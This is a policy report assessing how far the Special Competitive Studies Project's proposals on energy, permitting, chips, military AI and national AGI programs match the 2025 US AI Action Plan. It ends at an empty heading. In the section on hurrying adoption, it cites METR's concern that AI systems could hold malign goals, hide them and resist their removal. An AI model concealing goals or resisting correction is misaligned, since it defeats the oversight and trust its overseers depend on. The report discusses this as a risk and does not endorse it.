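# SCSP's 2025 recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan

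## SCSP and its submission to the White House

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American think tank that advises the US government on technology and national security, especially artificial intelligence (AI). In early 2025 the White House invited the public to suggest policies for a national AI Action Plan, and SCSP responded. When the White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, SCSP (2025) welcomed it in a press release the same day and said its main themes "align broadly" with the group's long-held vision. Testing that claim takes some care because SCSP has made many recommendations in many documents over the years, and thousands of other people were advising the White House at the same time.

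### From a commission to a think tank

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its executive director was Ylli Bajraktari, who had been chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, so companies that sell computing power were represented from the start. In March 2021 the commission delivered a 756-page final report, urging the country to spend whatever it took to keep its lead in innovation.

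The commission's mandate then ran out, but its staff wanted to continue. According to an admiring account in AI Today (2025), a magazine that promotes SCSP's AI+ Expo, Henry Kissinger suggested reviving the model of the Special Studies Project, which he had led for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in the 1950s. That project had gathered people from business, the military and universities to write reports on national policy, and the new one would focus on AI and the threat from China. Schmidt agreed and brought the commission's team to SCSP. His philanthropy funded it, and Bajraktari became chief executive. Unlike the commission, SCSP has no mandate from Congress, and officials can decide how much weight to give its advice.

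SCSP describes its mission as positioning America to win a "techno-economic competition" by 2030, and treats the years 2025 to 2030 as the critical window. It names both China and Russia as rivals, but China is the one that matters on AI. Bajraktari told AI Today that "if we lose here, we will lose on everything." In this view, matters that governments usually handle separately, such as power plants, chip exports and military software, are parts of one contest, and anything that slows American companies down looks like a security problem. The Trump administration holds much the same view, so a fair amount of agreement between the two was likely from the start.

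### The request and the July plan

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which required an action plan within 180 days. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60*, the order assigned the plan to the president's science adviser, the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, and the national security adviser.

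The science adviser's office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), then asked the public for ideas. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 6 February. The coordination office for federal computing research, known as NITRD, issued it on OSTP's behalf. According to NITRD's summary, the government wanted to know which priority actions would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep needless requirements from hampering private companies. Anyone could reply, including universities, businesses and state or tribal governments. According to the consultancy Access Partnership, OSTP encouraged comment on topics including chips and data centers, cybersecurity, intellectual property, export controls and open-source AI. Comments were due by 15 March.

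The plan that came out in July is 23 pages long by the count of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. The three officials who wrote it held the posts named in the January order: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan has three "pillars". The first, on innovation, covers deregulation and the use of AI by government and the armed forces. The second, on infrastructure, covers permits, the electric grid, chip factories, and secure data centers. The third, on international diplomacy and security, covers the sale of American AI abroad and the controls that keep advanced chips from rivals.

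Almost everything in the plan is a recommendation. Each topic ends with a list headed "Recommended Policy Actions", whose items typically give a task to a federal agency. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 of them. None changes a regulation or spends money until an agency writes the rule or signs the contract, or Congress passes a law. Trump gave part of the plan more force on the day of its release by signing three executive orders. One aimed to speed up permits for data centers, another promoted exports of American AI, and the third required ideological neutrality in the AI models that the government buys. OSTP oversees the rest, according to the House Science Committee (2026), which held a hearing on the plan in January 2026. The Wilson Center found that by 27 August 2026 a majority of the recommendations had made progress that outsiders could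 verify, though this does not mean they were complete.

### What SCSP told the White House

SCSP submitted its response to OSTP during the five weeks between the request and the March deadline. *Winning the AI Race*, Bajraktari's piece in SCSP's July newsletter, mentions the response twice, both times briefly. Bajraktari first cites it as one example of SCSP recommendations that fit the plan's general push for American dominance through faster innovation. He later writes that the response and an SCSP transition memo both stressed the "strategic urgency" of building large, secure computing sites with plenty of power. Neither passage names an agency, a deadline or a sum of money.

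SCSP made more detailed proposals in memos to the president in January 2025, before the White House had asked for comments. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), for example, argues for national "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. The memos are good evidence of what SCSP wanted that winter but not of what it put in the submission, although it would have been natural to reuse the material.

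Near the end of the newsletter, Bajraktari also quotes a sentence saying that the action plan should ultimately secure American leadership in AI and arrive at "prosperous and secure artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The goal is certainly SCSP's, but Bajraktari says only that SCSP "has underscored" it and names no document. The sentence probably comes from the submission to OSTP, since it says what a "National AI Action Plan" *should* aim at, which suggests that SCSP wrote it while the government was still collecting suggestions.

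The July plan instead describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, in an introduction that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) published with its own comments. The reasoning is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. This goal concerns size and market position, whereas SCSP's is to reach a particular capability. A country could supply most of the world's chips and models without being first to AGI, and a small group of laboratories could get there first in a country with a modest share of the market. A week after the plan's release, Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) ran under a headline stating that the plan does not address AGI or superintelligence. The writer was concerned that such systems would make it even harder to see how an AI reaches its results. SCSP would have had other reasons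 to mind the omission, since Bajraktari calls the AGI objective "necessary" in the same newsletter that praises the plan.

The match is closer on regulation, though not as close as Bajraktari suggests. SCSP wants the government to concentrate on "high-consequence" uses of AI, those where a failure could do serious damage, and to leave the rest largely alone. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, fully adopts the call for lighter regulation but only partly adopts the call for targeted oversight. It describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and asks OSTP to collect complaints about federal rules that hold AI back, and the budget office to work with agencies on revising or repealing them. It would also steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI laws, while promising not to interfere with "prudent" ones. Bajraktari presents another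 item, a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations that may have put too much liability on AI companies, as being in line with SCSP's view of oversight. Easing off on investigations is compatible with watching dangerous uses closely, but it does nothing to bring that about. The plan's recommendations for testing frameworks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and readiness to respond to AI incidents are better evidence of targeted oversight. They would help the government learn what can go wrong, but they don't require high-consequence uses to meet any standard.

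### Why a match does not prove influence

If the White House recommended something that SCSP had proposed, that alone would not show that SCSP influenced the decision, because many others were also making proposals to the White House.

OSTP received 10,068 responses. Of these, 9,313 came from individuals, and around 95% of those dealt with AI and copyright, often in a few angry lines. For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, selected 721 responses from organizations as the most likely to contain real policy ideas. It then used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them. Infrastructure accounted for 1,129 of these, nearly a quarter, and export controls for 194, or about 4%. The counts show only the rough scale, because a recommendation could fall under several topics and one organization could make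 many on the same subject.

The content overlaps too. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that common infrastructure requests included faster permits for energy projects, leases of federal land for data centers, and wider use of categorical exclusions, which exempt whole classes of projects from detailed environmental review. All of these have counterparts in the July plan or the accompanying executive order on data centers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CNAS and the Business Roundtable all called for infrastructure and energy reform. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly 67* lists notable proposals, including Google's request for transmission and permitting reform and IFP's plan for "Special Compute Zones" with AI clusters of at least five gigawatts.

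A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Call the chance that SCSP influenced a given passage one's *prior*, the probability before looking at whether the texts match. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after seeing a match = prior odds × (chance of a match if SCSP had influence ÷ chance of a match if it had none).

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that influence would have guaranteed a match. The prior probability of influence is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If permitting reform had a 90% chance of appearing in the plan anyway, the fraction on the right is about 1.1, and the probability of influence rises from 10% to 11%. For an unusual proposal that had only a 5% chance of getting in without SCSP's help, the fraction is 20, and the probability rises from 10% to 69%. Any reasonable choice of numbers would show that agreement on something peculiar to SCSP would be substantial evidence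 of influence, while agreement on what everyone wanted is almost none.

Although far fewer recommendations concerned export controls, SCSP's proposals on them were only slightly more distinctive. Think tanks tended to concentrate on security and export controls, and IFP found that technology to locate exported chips, which the White House later endorsed, was already a recurring request.

Even if SCSP influenced the plan, it is doubtful that its submission of early 2025 was the cause. Bajraktari claims close alignment across nearly the whole plan, but cites other work in the newsletter for topics beyond general posture and infrastructure. For the export of complete packages of American AI technology, Bajraktari cites a 2022 SCSP report, and for workforce training, a separate memo. Bajraktari also writes that SCSP has "long advocated" the plan's measures on military adoption and has supported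 chip controls since its founding. SCSP may still have had influence, since ideas that a group has repeated for years may well reach officials through meetings, former colleagues or old reports, which is arguably how think tanks usually work.

Official statements do not establish whether SCSP influenced the plan. The House Science Committee wrote that the plan "incorporates the feedback" from more than 10,000 comments, but this cannot mean much, because most of those comments were about copyright and none of the plan's pillars is. Another respondent, the Institute for Security and Technology, also saw a resemblance, and was "heartened" to find many of its key issues reflected in the administration's executive orders (IST, 2025). Both groups may be right about the resemblance, but better evidence of influence would be an official crediting SCSP, distinctive SCSP wording in the plan, or the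 plan's adoption of an unusual proposal that only SCSP had made.

Comparing SCSP's proposals with the July plan can show only how far they agree, so this report gives each proposal one of four verdicts. A proposal is *adopted* if the plan recommends substantially the same step for the same purpose. It is *partly adopted* if the plan takes up only some of its elements, or shares its aim but chooses a weaker or vaguer means, as with SCSP's proposal on oversight. It is *absent* if the plan has no recommendation on the point, as with the goal of AGI. It is *contrary* if the plan recommends something that would block or reverse it. The verdicts apply to the plan as published on 23 July 2025 and don't cover what agencies did afterwards, since agencies can ignore the plan's recommendations or carry out ideas it left out.

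## Computing power and energy

The submission's call for large, secure computing sites with plenty of power, as Bajraktari reports it, was broad. Other SCSP documents give the practical detail. SCSP's *Future Tech Transition* (2025), the January memo that Bajraktari cites alongside the submission, never mentions data centers. It recommends a national infrastructure initiative within the administration's first year, covering bioreactors, satellite networks, and energy technologies such as small modular reactors, fusion and advanced batteries.

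SCSP's most concrete proposals are in *AI+Energy* (2024), a report from the month before. SCSP wanted federal agencies to enforce strict deadlines for environmental reviews and permits, move applications online, modernize the grid, and offer tax credits and loan guarantees to private investors. SCSP was less specific about chips. In its July press release, it said that it had consistently argued for investment in semiconductors and data centers, but it didn't name a program or a sum.

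### Does China's electricity lead matter?

SCSP made its energy argument most directly in the January AGI memo. China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2022 and the United States about 4,439. SCSP inferred from this that China had more capacity for sustained, heavy computing. The gap has since widened, as China's annual total has passed 10,000 TWh while the American total has grown only slowly.

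The inference is weak, however, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that a very large AI cluster draws one gigawatt and runs all year:

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 TWh

8.76 TWh ÷ 4,439 TWh ≈ 0.2%

Twenty such clusters would use about 4% of the electricity the United States generated in 2022. China generates more electricity, but it also supplies more than four times as many people and an enormous manufacturing sector, and the electricity they use isn't available for training models.

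Growth in demand is more of a worry. The Atlantic Council's *To win the AI race, the US needs an all-of-the-above energy strategy* (2025) cites a high-growth scenario from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, in which data centers use about 9.1% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 4% in 2023. If total consumption equaled the memo's 4,439 TWh in both years, data centers would need roughly 226 TWh more, the output of 26 gigawatts of generation running continuously. That is a lot to build in seven years, though far less than the US would need to close China's lead of 4,500 TWh.

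Annual totals also don't show where and when power is available. A cluster needs its gigawatt in one place at every hour, including the hottest afternoon of the year, when air conditioning raises demand. Majkut (2025), in *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal*, describes the American grid as already constrained, with limited spare capacity. Even where a region has power to spare, the local utility may have to build substations and transmission lines before it can connect the site, which can take longer than building the data center.

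China's figures are better evidence of how fast it can build, and SCSP has a point here. The White House makes a similar argument in its July plan but overstates it by writing that American energy capacity "has stagnated since the 1970s". US electricity generation has roughly doubled since the late 1970s and leveled off only in the mid-2000s. A useful test of any of these policies is whether it gets reliable power to a particular site sooner.

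### Permits and federal land

Much of the July plan's infrastructure pillar concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as granting permits or leasing public land. The plan recommends new categorical exclusions from detailed study for data centers and encourages agencies to use one another's exclusions. The White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), signed the same day, covers AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and large supporting projects such as power plants, transmission lines and chip factories. It gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help such projects.

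An exclusion goes further than the strict deadlines SCSP proposed in December 2024, because it lets an agency skip the detailed review instead of finishing it on time. But SCSP wanted deadlines across the energy sector, and neither the plan nor the order sets deadlines that broad. SCSP's proposal on environmental reviews is therefore *partly adopted*.

The match is much closer on FAST-41, where SCSP's proposal is *adopted*. Under this fast track, named after Title 41 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of 2015, a federal council publishes a timetable for the permits a project needs, so the developer and the public can see which agency is late. Environmental laws still apply. SCSP had named the act as a way to speed up energy projects, and the plan would extend the process to all eligible data centers and the energy projects that serve them. The order lets the council put a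 project on its public dashboard first and then move it to full FAST-41 coverage.

SCSP also wanted agencies to move permitting to digital platforms and simplify their application forms. The plan recommends that more agencies join PermitAI, an Energy Department project that applies AI to environmental reviews. Bajraktari counts this as a match with SCSP's push for digital permits. The recommendation seems *partly adopted*, since faster reading and drafting inside an agency won't necessarily make the application simpler.

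The plan also tells agencies with large landholdings to identify sites for data centers and their power plants. Under the order, the Interior and Energy departments authorize projects on suitable sites, and the Defense Department can competitively lease land on military bases. The submission's call for large sites with plenty of power therefore counts as *adopted*, although a call that broad is easy to satisfy. President Biden had already sought to put AI data centers on federal sites in a January 2025 order, which Trump's order revoked.

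All these measures speed up only the decisions that federal agencies make. A privately financed data center on private land may need no federal permit, in which case NEPA doesn't apply. Its developer is more likely to be waiting for the utility. Permitting reform should help most with long transmission lines, gas pipelines and projects on federal land.

### The grid and new sources of power

The plan proposes to keep power plants from closing "prematurely", get more out of existing power lines, and connect new plants that can run on demand. It also suggests drawing on backup generators at peak times and finding ways for large customers to cut their use when supply is tight. The last idea could matter a good deal because a data center that can pause some of its work for a few hours a year needs less new capacity. The plan doesn't say which customers would have to cut their use or what they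 would get in return.

SCSP asked for advanced sensors, AI-powered grid management, microgrids (small networks that can run on their own) and more storage. The plan includes advanced grid management but not microgrids or batteries, so SCSP's grid program is *partly adopted*. SCSP also wanted faster permits, "particularly for advanced nuclear reactors and renewable energy projects". The executive order's list of power equipment covers gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and any other "dispatchable baseload" source, but leaves out wind and solar. SCSP's request on renewables is *absent* from the plan. This is odd for a strategy built on speed, because solar farms and batteries are among the quicker things to build, though they can't by themselves power a computing cluster through a week of cloudy weather.

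John Miller, an energy analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, saw little near-term help with power in the plan, writing that it had no new policy recommendations to relieve the main power constraints on data centers, according to Energy Central's *Energy impacts of Trump's new "action plan" for AI*. The new power sources the plan prefers would not relieve those constraints soon. They are enhanced geothermal energy, which makes power by circulating water through hot rock that drillers have fractured; nuclear fission, which splits heavy atoms and runs today's reactors; and nuclear fusion, which joins light atoms.

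SCSP is especially interested in fusion. Its *Next Gen Energy Action Plan* (2024) claimed that commercial fusion "could rewire the geopolitics of energy entirely", and SCSP later set up a commission on how to scale it up. *Fusion Power*, an undated SCSP slide presentation, asks for a one-time $10 billion investment in infrastructure, research and shared-cost programs, and for a "Fusion Lead" in the Energy Department with a budget and the authority to shape policy.

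The July plan calls for the government to "embrace" these sources but includes neither the $10 billion nor the official. SCSP's broader energy research program, which also covered advanced fission and geothermal, is therefore *partly adopted*, while its two specific requests on fusion are *absent*. Fusion is a poor answer to the shortage that the AGI memo describes, because SCSP itself treats 2025 to 2030 as the decisive years and no fusion plant was selling electricity when the plan came out. It may still deserve the money for other reasons.

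### Chip factories

In its AGI memo, SCSP cites analysts who estimate that China's government has pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s, at least double the American federal figure. The main American program, created by the CHIPS Act of 2022, subsidizes chip factories and research. The July plan keeps the program but directs the Commerce Department to seek a strong return for taxpayers, remove "extraneous" conditions from the subsidies, and check that grants and research speed up the use of AI in chipmaking. It also calls for lighter regulation of chip factories.

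Fewer conditions may well get a factory open sooner, but they don't add to the money available, and SCSP's argument was about investment. SCSP's position on domestic chip manufacturing is *partly adopted*.

### A national infrastructure bank

SCSP's most distinctive economic proposal, made in its January AGI memo, was a national infrastructure bank to finance very large AGI projects that would take many years to pay off. The bank's models were the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, which support American business abroad, and sovereign wealth funds, through which governments invest public money.

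The bank could lend at low interest, guarantee private loans, or buy a share of the project (equity). A guarantee is a promise to repay the lender if the borrower defaults, so the lender would accept a lower rate. In a hypothetical case, a developer that borrows $7 billion at 6% instead of 8% saves $140 million a year in interest. SCSP hoped guarantees would attract private capital and spare limited federal funds, since they cost the government little at the start. But taxpayers carry the loss if the project fails. With equity, taxpayers can lose their stake but also share in any profit.

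The July plan has no such bank, so the proposal is *absent*. The plan proposes a better "financial market for compute", with spot and forward markets where start-ups and academics could buy computing time without signing a long contract, but this wouldn't finance construction.

The executive order comes closer by directing the Commerce Department to launch a financial support initiative for qualifying projects. That support "could include" loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a project produces). The order does not mention equity, and it depends on money that Congress has already approved. Under the order, federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost will normally not trigger environmental review under NEPA, so a developer could take a public loan for 40% of a data center's cost without the loan prompting a review.

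Whether the country needs the bank is debatable. The biggest technology companies can raise money for data centers without it. The case for the bank is stronger for a long transmission line or the first reactor of a new design, which private lenders may find too risky even when the public would benefit.

### A rival idea: Special Compute Zones

The Institute for Progress (IFP), whose analysis of the public comments appeared above, also submitted its own response, which put the data center buildout first among its recommendations (IFP, 2025). It proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where federal agencies would coordinate to get AI clusters of at least five gigawatts built quickly. That minimum is 50 times the 100 megawatts in Trump's order. A five-gigawatt cluster running all year would use 43.8 TWh, about 1% of US electricity generation in 2022.

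IFP's proposal covers security as well as size. IFP sees a market failure in security because AI companies are racing each other, and one that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers may fall behind. IFP would therefore tie government help with energy and permits to security requirements. A company that protected its models properly would get power sooner, so security would no longer put it at a disadvantage.

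SCSP wanted secure sites too, but *AI+Energy* and the January memo on future technology treat security and faster building as separate tasks. The memo proposes "regional innovation zones", with pilots in five regions within two years, but these are for technologies such as robots and self-driving vehicles. The July plan also separates the two tasks. It would keep adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure and set security standards for the most sensitive government data centers, but it doesn't require developers to protect their models in return for faster permits.

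IFP's proposal seems better designed because the government would get something in return for its help. Planning a whole region at once also directly addresses the shortage of power lines and plants. But five gigawatts of new demand could overwhelm a local grid if the new plants came late. The White House's approach can use smaller amounts of spare capacity around the country, which is probably quicker at first.

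### Electricity bills and environmental review

Households may end up paying for new lines and power plants, because a utility usually recovers those costs from all its customers. If it builds for a data center that then uses less power than expected, or never opens, everyone else's bills can rise. But a large customer that pays its full share can lower bills by helping to cover the fixed costs of the existing grid. The outcome depends on the contract, which sets who pays for the connection and who owes what if the demand fails to appear. The plan promises an affordable grid but has no recommendation on how to divide these costs. Keeping old plants open can also be expensive if they were closing because they lost money.

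Neighbors often learn from environmental review what a project will do to their air and water, and an exclusion from review can deprive them of that information. The plan goes further on wetlands and streams, suggesting that the government explore a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers and, if it adopts one, require no notice before construction. Regulators might then learn about damage only after it had happened.

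Defenders can answer that exclusions are meant for actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment, and that other federal and state laws still apply. The first point depends on how carefully agencies choose the exclusions, and the order lets each agency rely on "any sufficient basis" it finds. Deadlines like those SCSP proposed would have been a safer way to save time, since the public would still get the study.

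### What had happened by late 2026

The Wilson Center's audit, which runs to 27 August 2026, found the most visible progress in permits and federal sites. QTS's expansion of a data center campus in Richmond became the first data center project to get FAST-41 coverage, followed by the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio. These two projects show that data centers can get fast-track permitting, but they don't show that it saves time.

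The Energy Department identified 16 federal sites as possible locations for data centers in April 2025, three months before the plan, and later chose four for a first round. At the Savannah River site in South Carolina, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power plant. The lease was not yet final, and the project still needed safety reviews and permits.

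Grid work was at an earlier stage. The Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades, including reconductoring, which replaces old wires with ones that can carry more power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large customers. The order may matter more than the permitting changes because it addresses the wait for a connection. In March 2026 the administration also asked Congress to address the effects of data centers on local communities.

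The Wilson Center found no completed data center, no new power capacity and no measurable cut in waiting times that it could credit to the plan. Companies were building data centers throughout this period, but most of those projects didn't depend on the plan. The audit attributes the slow results to how hard it has become to build infrastructure in America, rather than to the administration. That is reasonable for power lines, because a year is very little time to build one.

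Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the lack of financing, because a government department can arrange financing faster than a builder can finish construction. The audit reports no loan or guarantee from the Commerce Department's initiative, and the government had not created the market in computing time either. Private firms had started on something similar. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to set up independent platforms for financing AI computing equipment. For chip manufacturing, the main result was an amended call for research proposals that now covers AI in chip design and production. The audit lists no results for fission, fusion or geothermal power.

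## Military adoption and national AGI programs

For years, SCSP has urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. In January 2025 it also proposed a much larger effort, a group of national programs to obtain AGI. Little connects either idea to the submission. The January AGI memo is far more detailed than Bajraktari's newsletter, which attributes no specific request to SCSP about which military uses should come first, how the Pentagon should buy and test software, what staff and data it needs, or who would be accountable for the results.

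### The moonshots in the January memo

SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, the web version of the AGI memo, describes an open contest between the United States and China, with the next level of AGI expected in 2025. America had better models and more money, and its private AI investment in 2023 was almost nine times China's. But SCSP thought China was better organized, because it had at least two national programs openly aimed at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The most ambitious American effort SCSP could cite was AI Next, a $2 billion campaign that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced more than six years earlier. The Chinese programs are good evidence that China's government wanted AGI, but not that the institutes were close to building it.

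SCSP recommended running several "moonshot" programs in parallel to acquire AGI for national security, instead of the "pilot programs" it thought the Biden administration had favored. It argued that AGI "is not a pure hardware game", so the country could afford more than one program and would be more likely to succeed by trying different approaches.

Whether that is right depends on how much the programs would get in each other's way. Suppose that one program has a 20% chance of success. Three independent programs with the same chance would do much better:

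1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

But if they had to share a fixed supply of chips and researchers, and this cut each one's chance to 7%, the advantage would vanish:

1 − 0.93³ ≈ 20%

Programs that rely on similar methods also tend to fail together, which lowers the first figure. SCSP itself seems to have considered hardware very important, since the same memo proposes the infrastructure bank for very large AGI projects.

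SCSP describes only one moonshot in any detail, a "world-class AGI cluster" on a military base in the Washington region. The location would give the government ready access to AGI applications, and military engineers and quick permits would shorten construction. The president's AI czar would oversee the project and a general would lead it, an arrangement modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

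SCSP's two models, Warp Speed and the Manhattan Project, were very different. Warp Speed paid companies to develop vaccines and ordered doses in advance, whereas the Manhattan Project made its bomb material in government-owned plants. SCSP's word "acquiring" suggests something closer to Warp Speed, but the memo lists "The Nationalization Issue", meaning the division of roles between government and companies, as a matter still to clarify. This is the biggest gap in the design, because the Pentagon could be either the AI companies' customer or their competitor.

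SCSP wanted the White House to start the programs by setting up a six-month steering committee. It would be modeled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists and technologists, in SCSP's account, drove the creation of radar and the atomic bomb. The new committee would report directly to the president and have its own resources. A small team of strategists in the vice president's office would then follow the long-term competition in related technologies, such as energy and networks. SCSP called for new "funding vehicle(s)" to pay for the moonshots but did not specify an amount.

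In the memo's most aggressive proposal, the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals had weaponized against the United States. SCSP meant systems for biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and propaganda. On the defensive side, officials who try to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons would also cover AGI. The government would require strong cybersecurity in AGI development and set rules for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to get the model. SCSP argued that the government had organized for cyber warfare too late, even though the Reagan administration was already thinking about attack and defense in the 1980s.

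There is no sign that the submission kept any of these proposals. The sentence about achieving "prosperous and secure" AGI, which probably comes from it, states the same goal as the memo, but Bajraktari's newsletter mentions no moonshot, Washington cluster, steering committee or attack option. This doesn't prove that SCSP had dropped them by March, because the newsletter was meant to show agreement with the White House, which gave Bajraktari good reason to leave out anything the White House had ignored.

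### What the July plan offers the Pentagon

About 19 of the plan's recommended actions name the Defense Department, by Breaking Defense's count. The one that would change daily work the most would have the Pentagon classify and evaluate the workflows in its major functions, such as the steps for ordering a spare part, and list the ones to automate first. Once a workflow was successfully automated, the Pentagon would try to switch it to AI permanently, as quickly as practicable. This is aimed at a problem SCSP raised in its memo, pil projects that never grow into anything larger, and SCSP's general call for faster military adoption counts as *adopted*. However, the plan doesn't define success or name an official to judge it, and a permanent switch is hard to undo once the people who knew the old process have left.

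The plan also calls for an "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground". A proving ground is a range where the military tests weapons. The virtual one would be a controlled environment for testing AI and autonomous systems, where a drone's software could fail many times without the loss of a drone. Bajraktari lists it among the actions that SCSP has long advocated, and on that basis it counts as *adopted*. The plan asks the Pentagon to begin by identifying the facility's technical, geographic, security and resource needs, so testing could be a long way off.

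As a third measure, the Pentagon would prepare for war by signing agreements with cloud companies that give it priority access to their computers in a national emergency. Most advanced AI chips are in commercial data centers, and a conflict could suddenly increase military demand for them. An agreement made in peacetime would settle whose work has to stop. This is cheaper than keeping spare computers idle, though it would be little help if an enemy had disabled the data center.

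The plan provides for emergency rights to use computers owned by others. SCSP's closest proposal is the Washington cluster, which would have given the government its own computer at all times. The plan has no such project, and emergency access serves too different a purpose to count as a partial match, so the cluster is rated *absent*.

To keep military AI secure, the plan would have the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the NSC and the government's standards institute, NIST, write technical standards for data centers that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. Agencies would also make more use of classified computing environments. The plan *partly adopts* SCSP's defensive proposals. The memo called for mandatory cybersecurity standards in AGI development, but the plan would have agencies "collaborate" with leading developers on protecting their work. This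 difference matters because a spy who can't get into a military data center may be able to steal the same model from the company that trained it.

The White House recommends that the Pentagon identify the skills it lacks, train people in them, and turn the Senior Military Colleges into centers of AI research and teaching. The intelligence agencies would help compare America's military use of AI with that of its rivals, collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects, and publish a standard for AI assurance, the work of checking that a system is secure and reliable. The plan doesn't recommend preparing the attack options that SCSP wanted from the NSC. Good intelligence on foreign projects would be essential to those options.

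### No national AGI program

The plan contains no government program to build or acquire AGI, so it omits SCSP's parallel moonshots and steering committee. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also criticized the plan for not addressing AGI, but wanted more discussion of how to govern such systems rather than a race to build them.

The White House almost certainly knew of the idea, because the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation in 2024 (The Washington Times, 2025). The Action Plan's omission of such a program fits its stated preference for "private-sector-led innovation", in which the government removes obstacles and buys the results.

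A DARPA-led program on interpretability (understanding why a model produces a given output), control, and resistance to hostile inputs is the closest thing to a moonshot in the plan. The program is closer to the response from IFP, which asked for research moonshots "to solve AI reliability and security", than to anything in SCSP's memo.

### Should the government hurry?

SCSP's strongest argument for speed and central direction is about organization. A department can run dozens of successful trials and still change nothing, because no one has the authority to move money from the old system to the new one. A committee with its own resources that answers to the president could settle disputes over such transfers. If AGI was only a few years away, the usual pace of military purchasing would also have been far too slow.

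AI systems are not reliable enough to adopt everywhere at that speed. The White House concedes in the plan that developers often can't explain a model's output, which makes models hard to use where lives are at stake. Small error rates also add up. If an AI agent completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets through ten steps without a mistake only about 90% of the time. METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) that these systems could plausibly end up with unintended or malign goals, hide them and resist attempts to remove them.

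Supporters of rapid adoption can reply that delay also has risks, and that the Pentagon can start with paperwork, where people can catch and correct mistakes. This is a good defense of the workflow program but not much of a defense of the Washington cluster, because a system that conceals its goals would be especially dangerous on a military base with access to secrets.

Testing is the obvious safeguard, but the Pentagon's testing was still at the pilot stage. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, describes the existing efforts as vendor-led. This is risky because a company has an interest in tests its own product will pass. FAS recommends that the Pentagon set safety thresholds when it buys a system, attack the system deliberately before deployment, and keep measuring its performance throughout its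 life. The proving ground could do some of this testing, but a simulation reveals only the failures that its designers have made possible, and a commander in a hurry may treat a passed simulation as permission to deploy.

A state AGI program could also make the race with China more dangerous. In its comments on the plan, CNAS supports extending the American lead but sees a tension in publicly calling for "dominance". SCSP's attack options make this problem worse. They are limited to systems weaponized against the United States, but from the outside, a cluster used to design weapons looks much like one used to design medicines. If Beijing believed that Washington was planning to destroy Chinese AGI systems, it would have reason to hide its work and speed it up.

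In January 2025 SCSP used the Manhattan Project as its model. Two months later its funder, Eric Schmidt, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, which argued against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would invite retaliation or sabotage. SCSP's defenders can answer that China was already racing and that the American government would have less control over what happened without a program of its own. This is plausible, but China would have a similar argument for responding in kind.

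Private companies were already ahead, which further weakens the case for a government program. In *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation told the White House that America owed its lead to the private sector. SCSP's own investment figures support this. A government program would have to compete for the same researchers and chips, so it might slow the laboratories it was meant to help.

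The best reply is that companies build what they can sell, and the armed forces need things that few other customers want, such as models that run on classified networks. That is a better reason for government purchases and secure data centers than for a rival effort to build AGI. If the government does fund a moonshot, IFP's idea seems the better use of the money, since companies in a race are likely to neglect both reliability and security.

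### The Pentagon and the Energy Department since the plan

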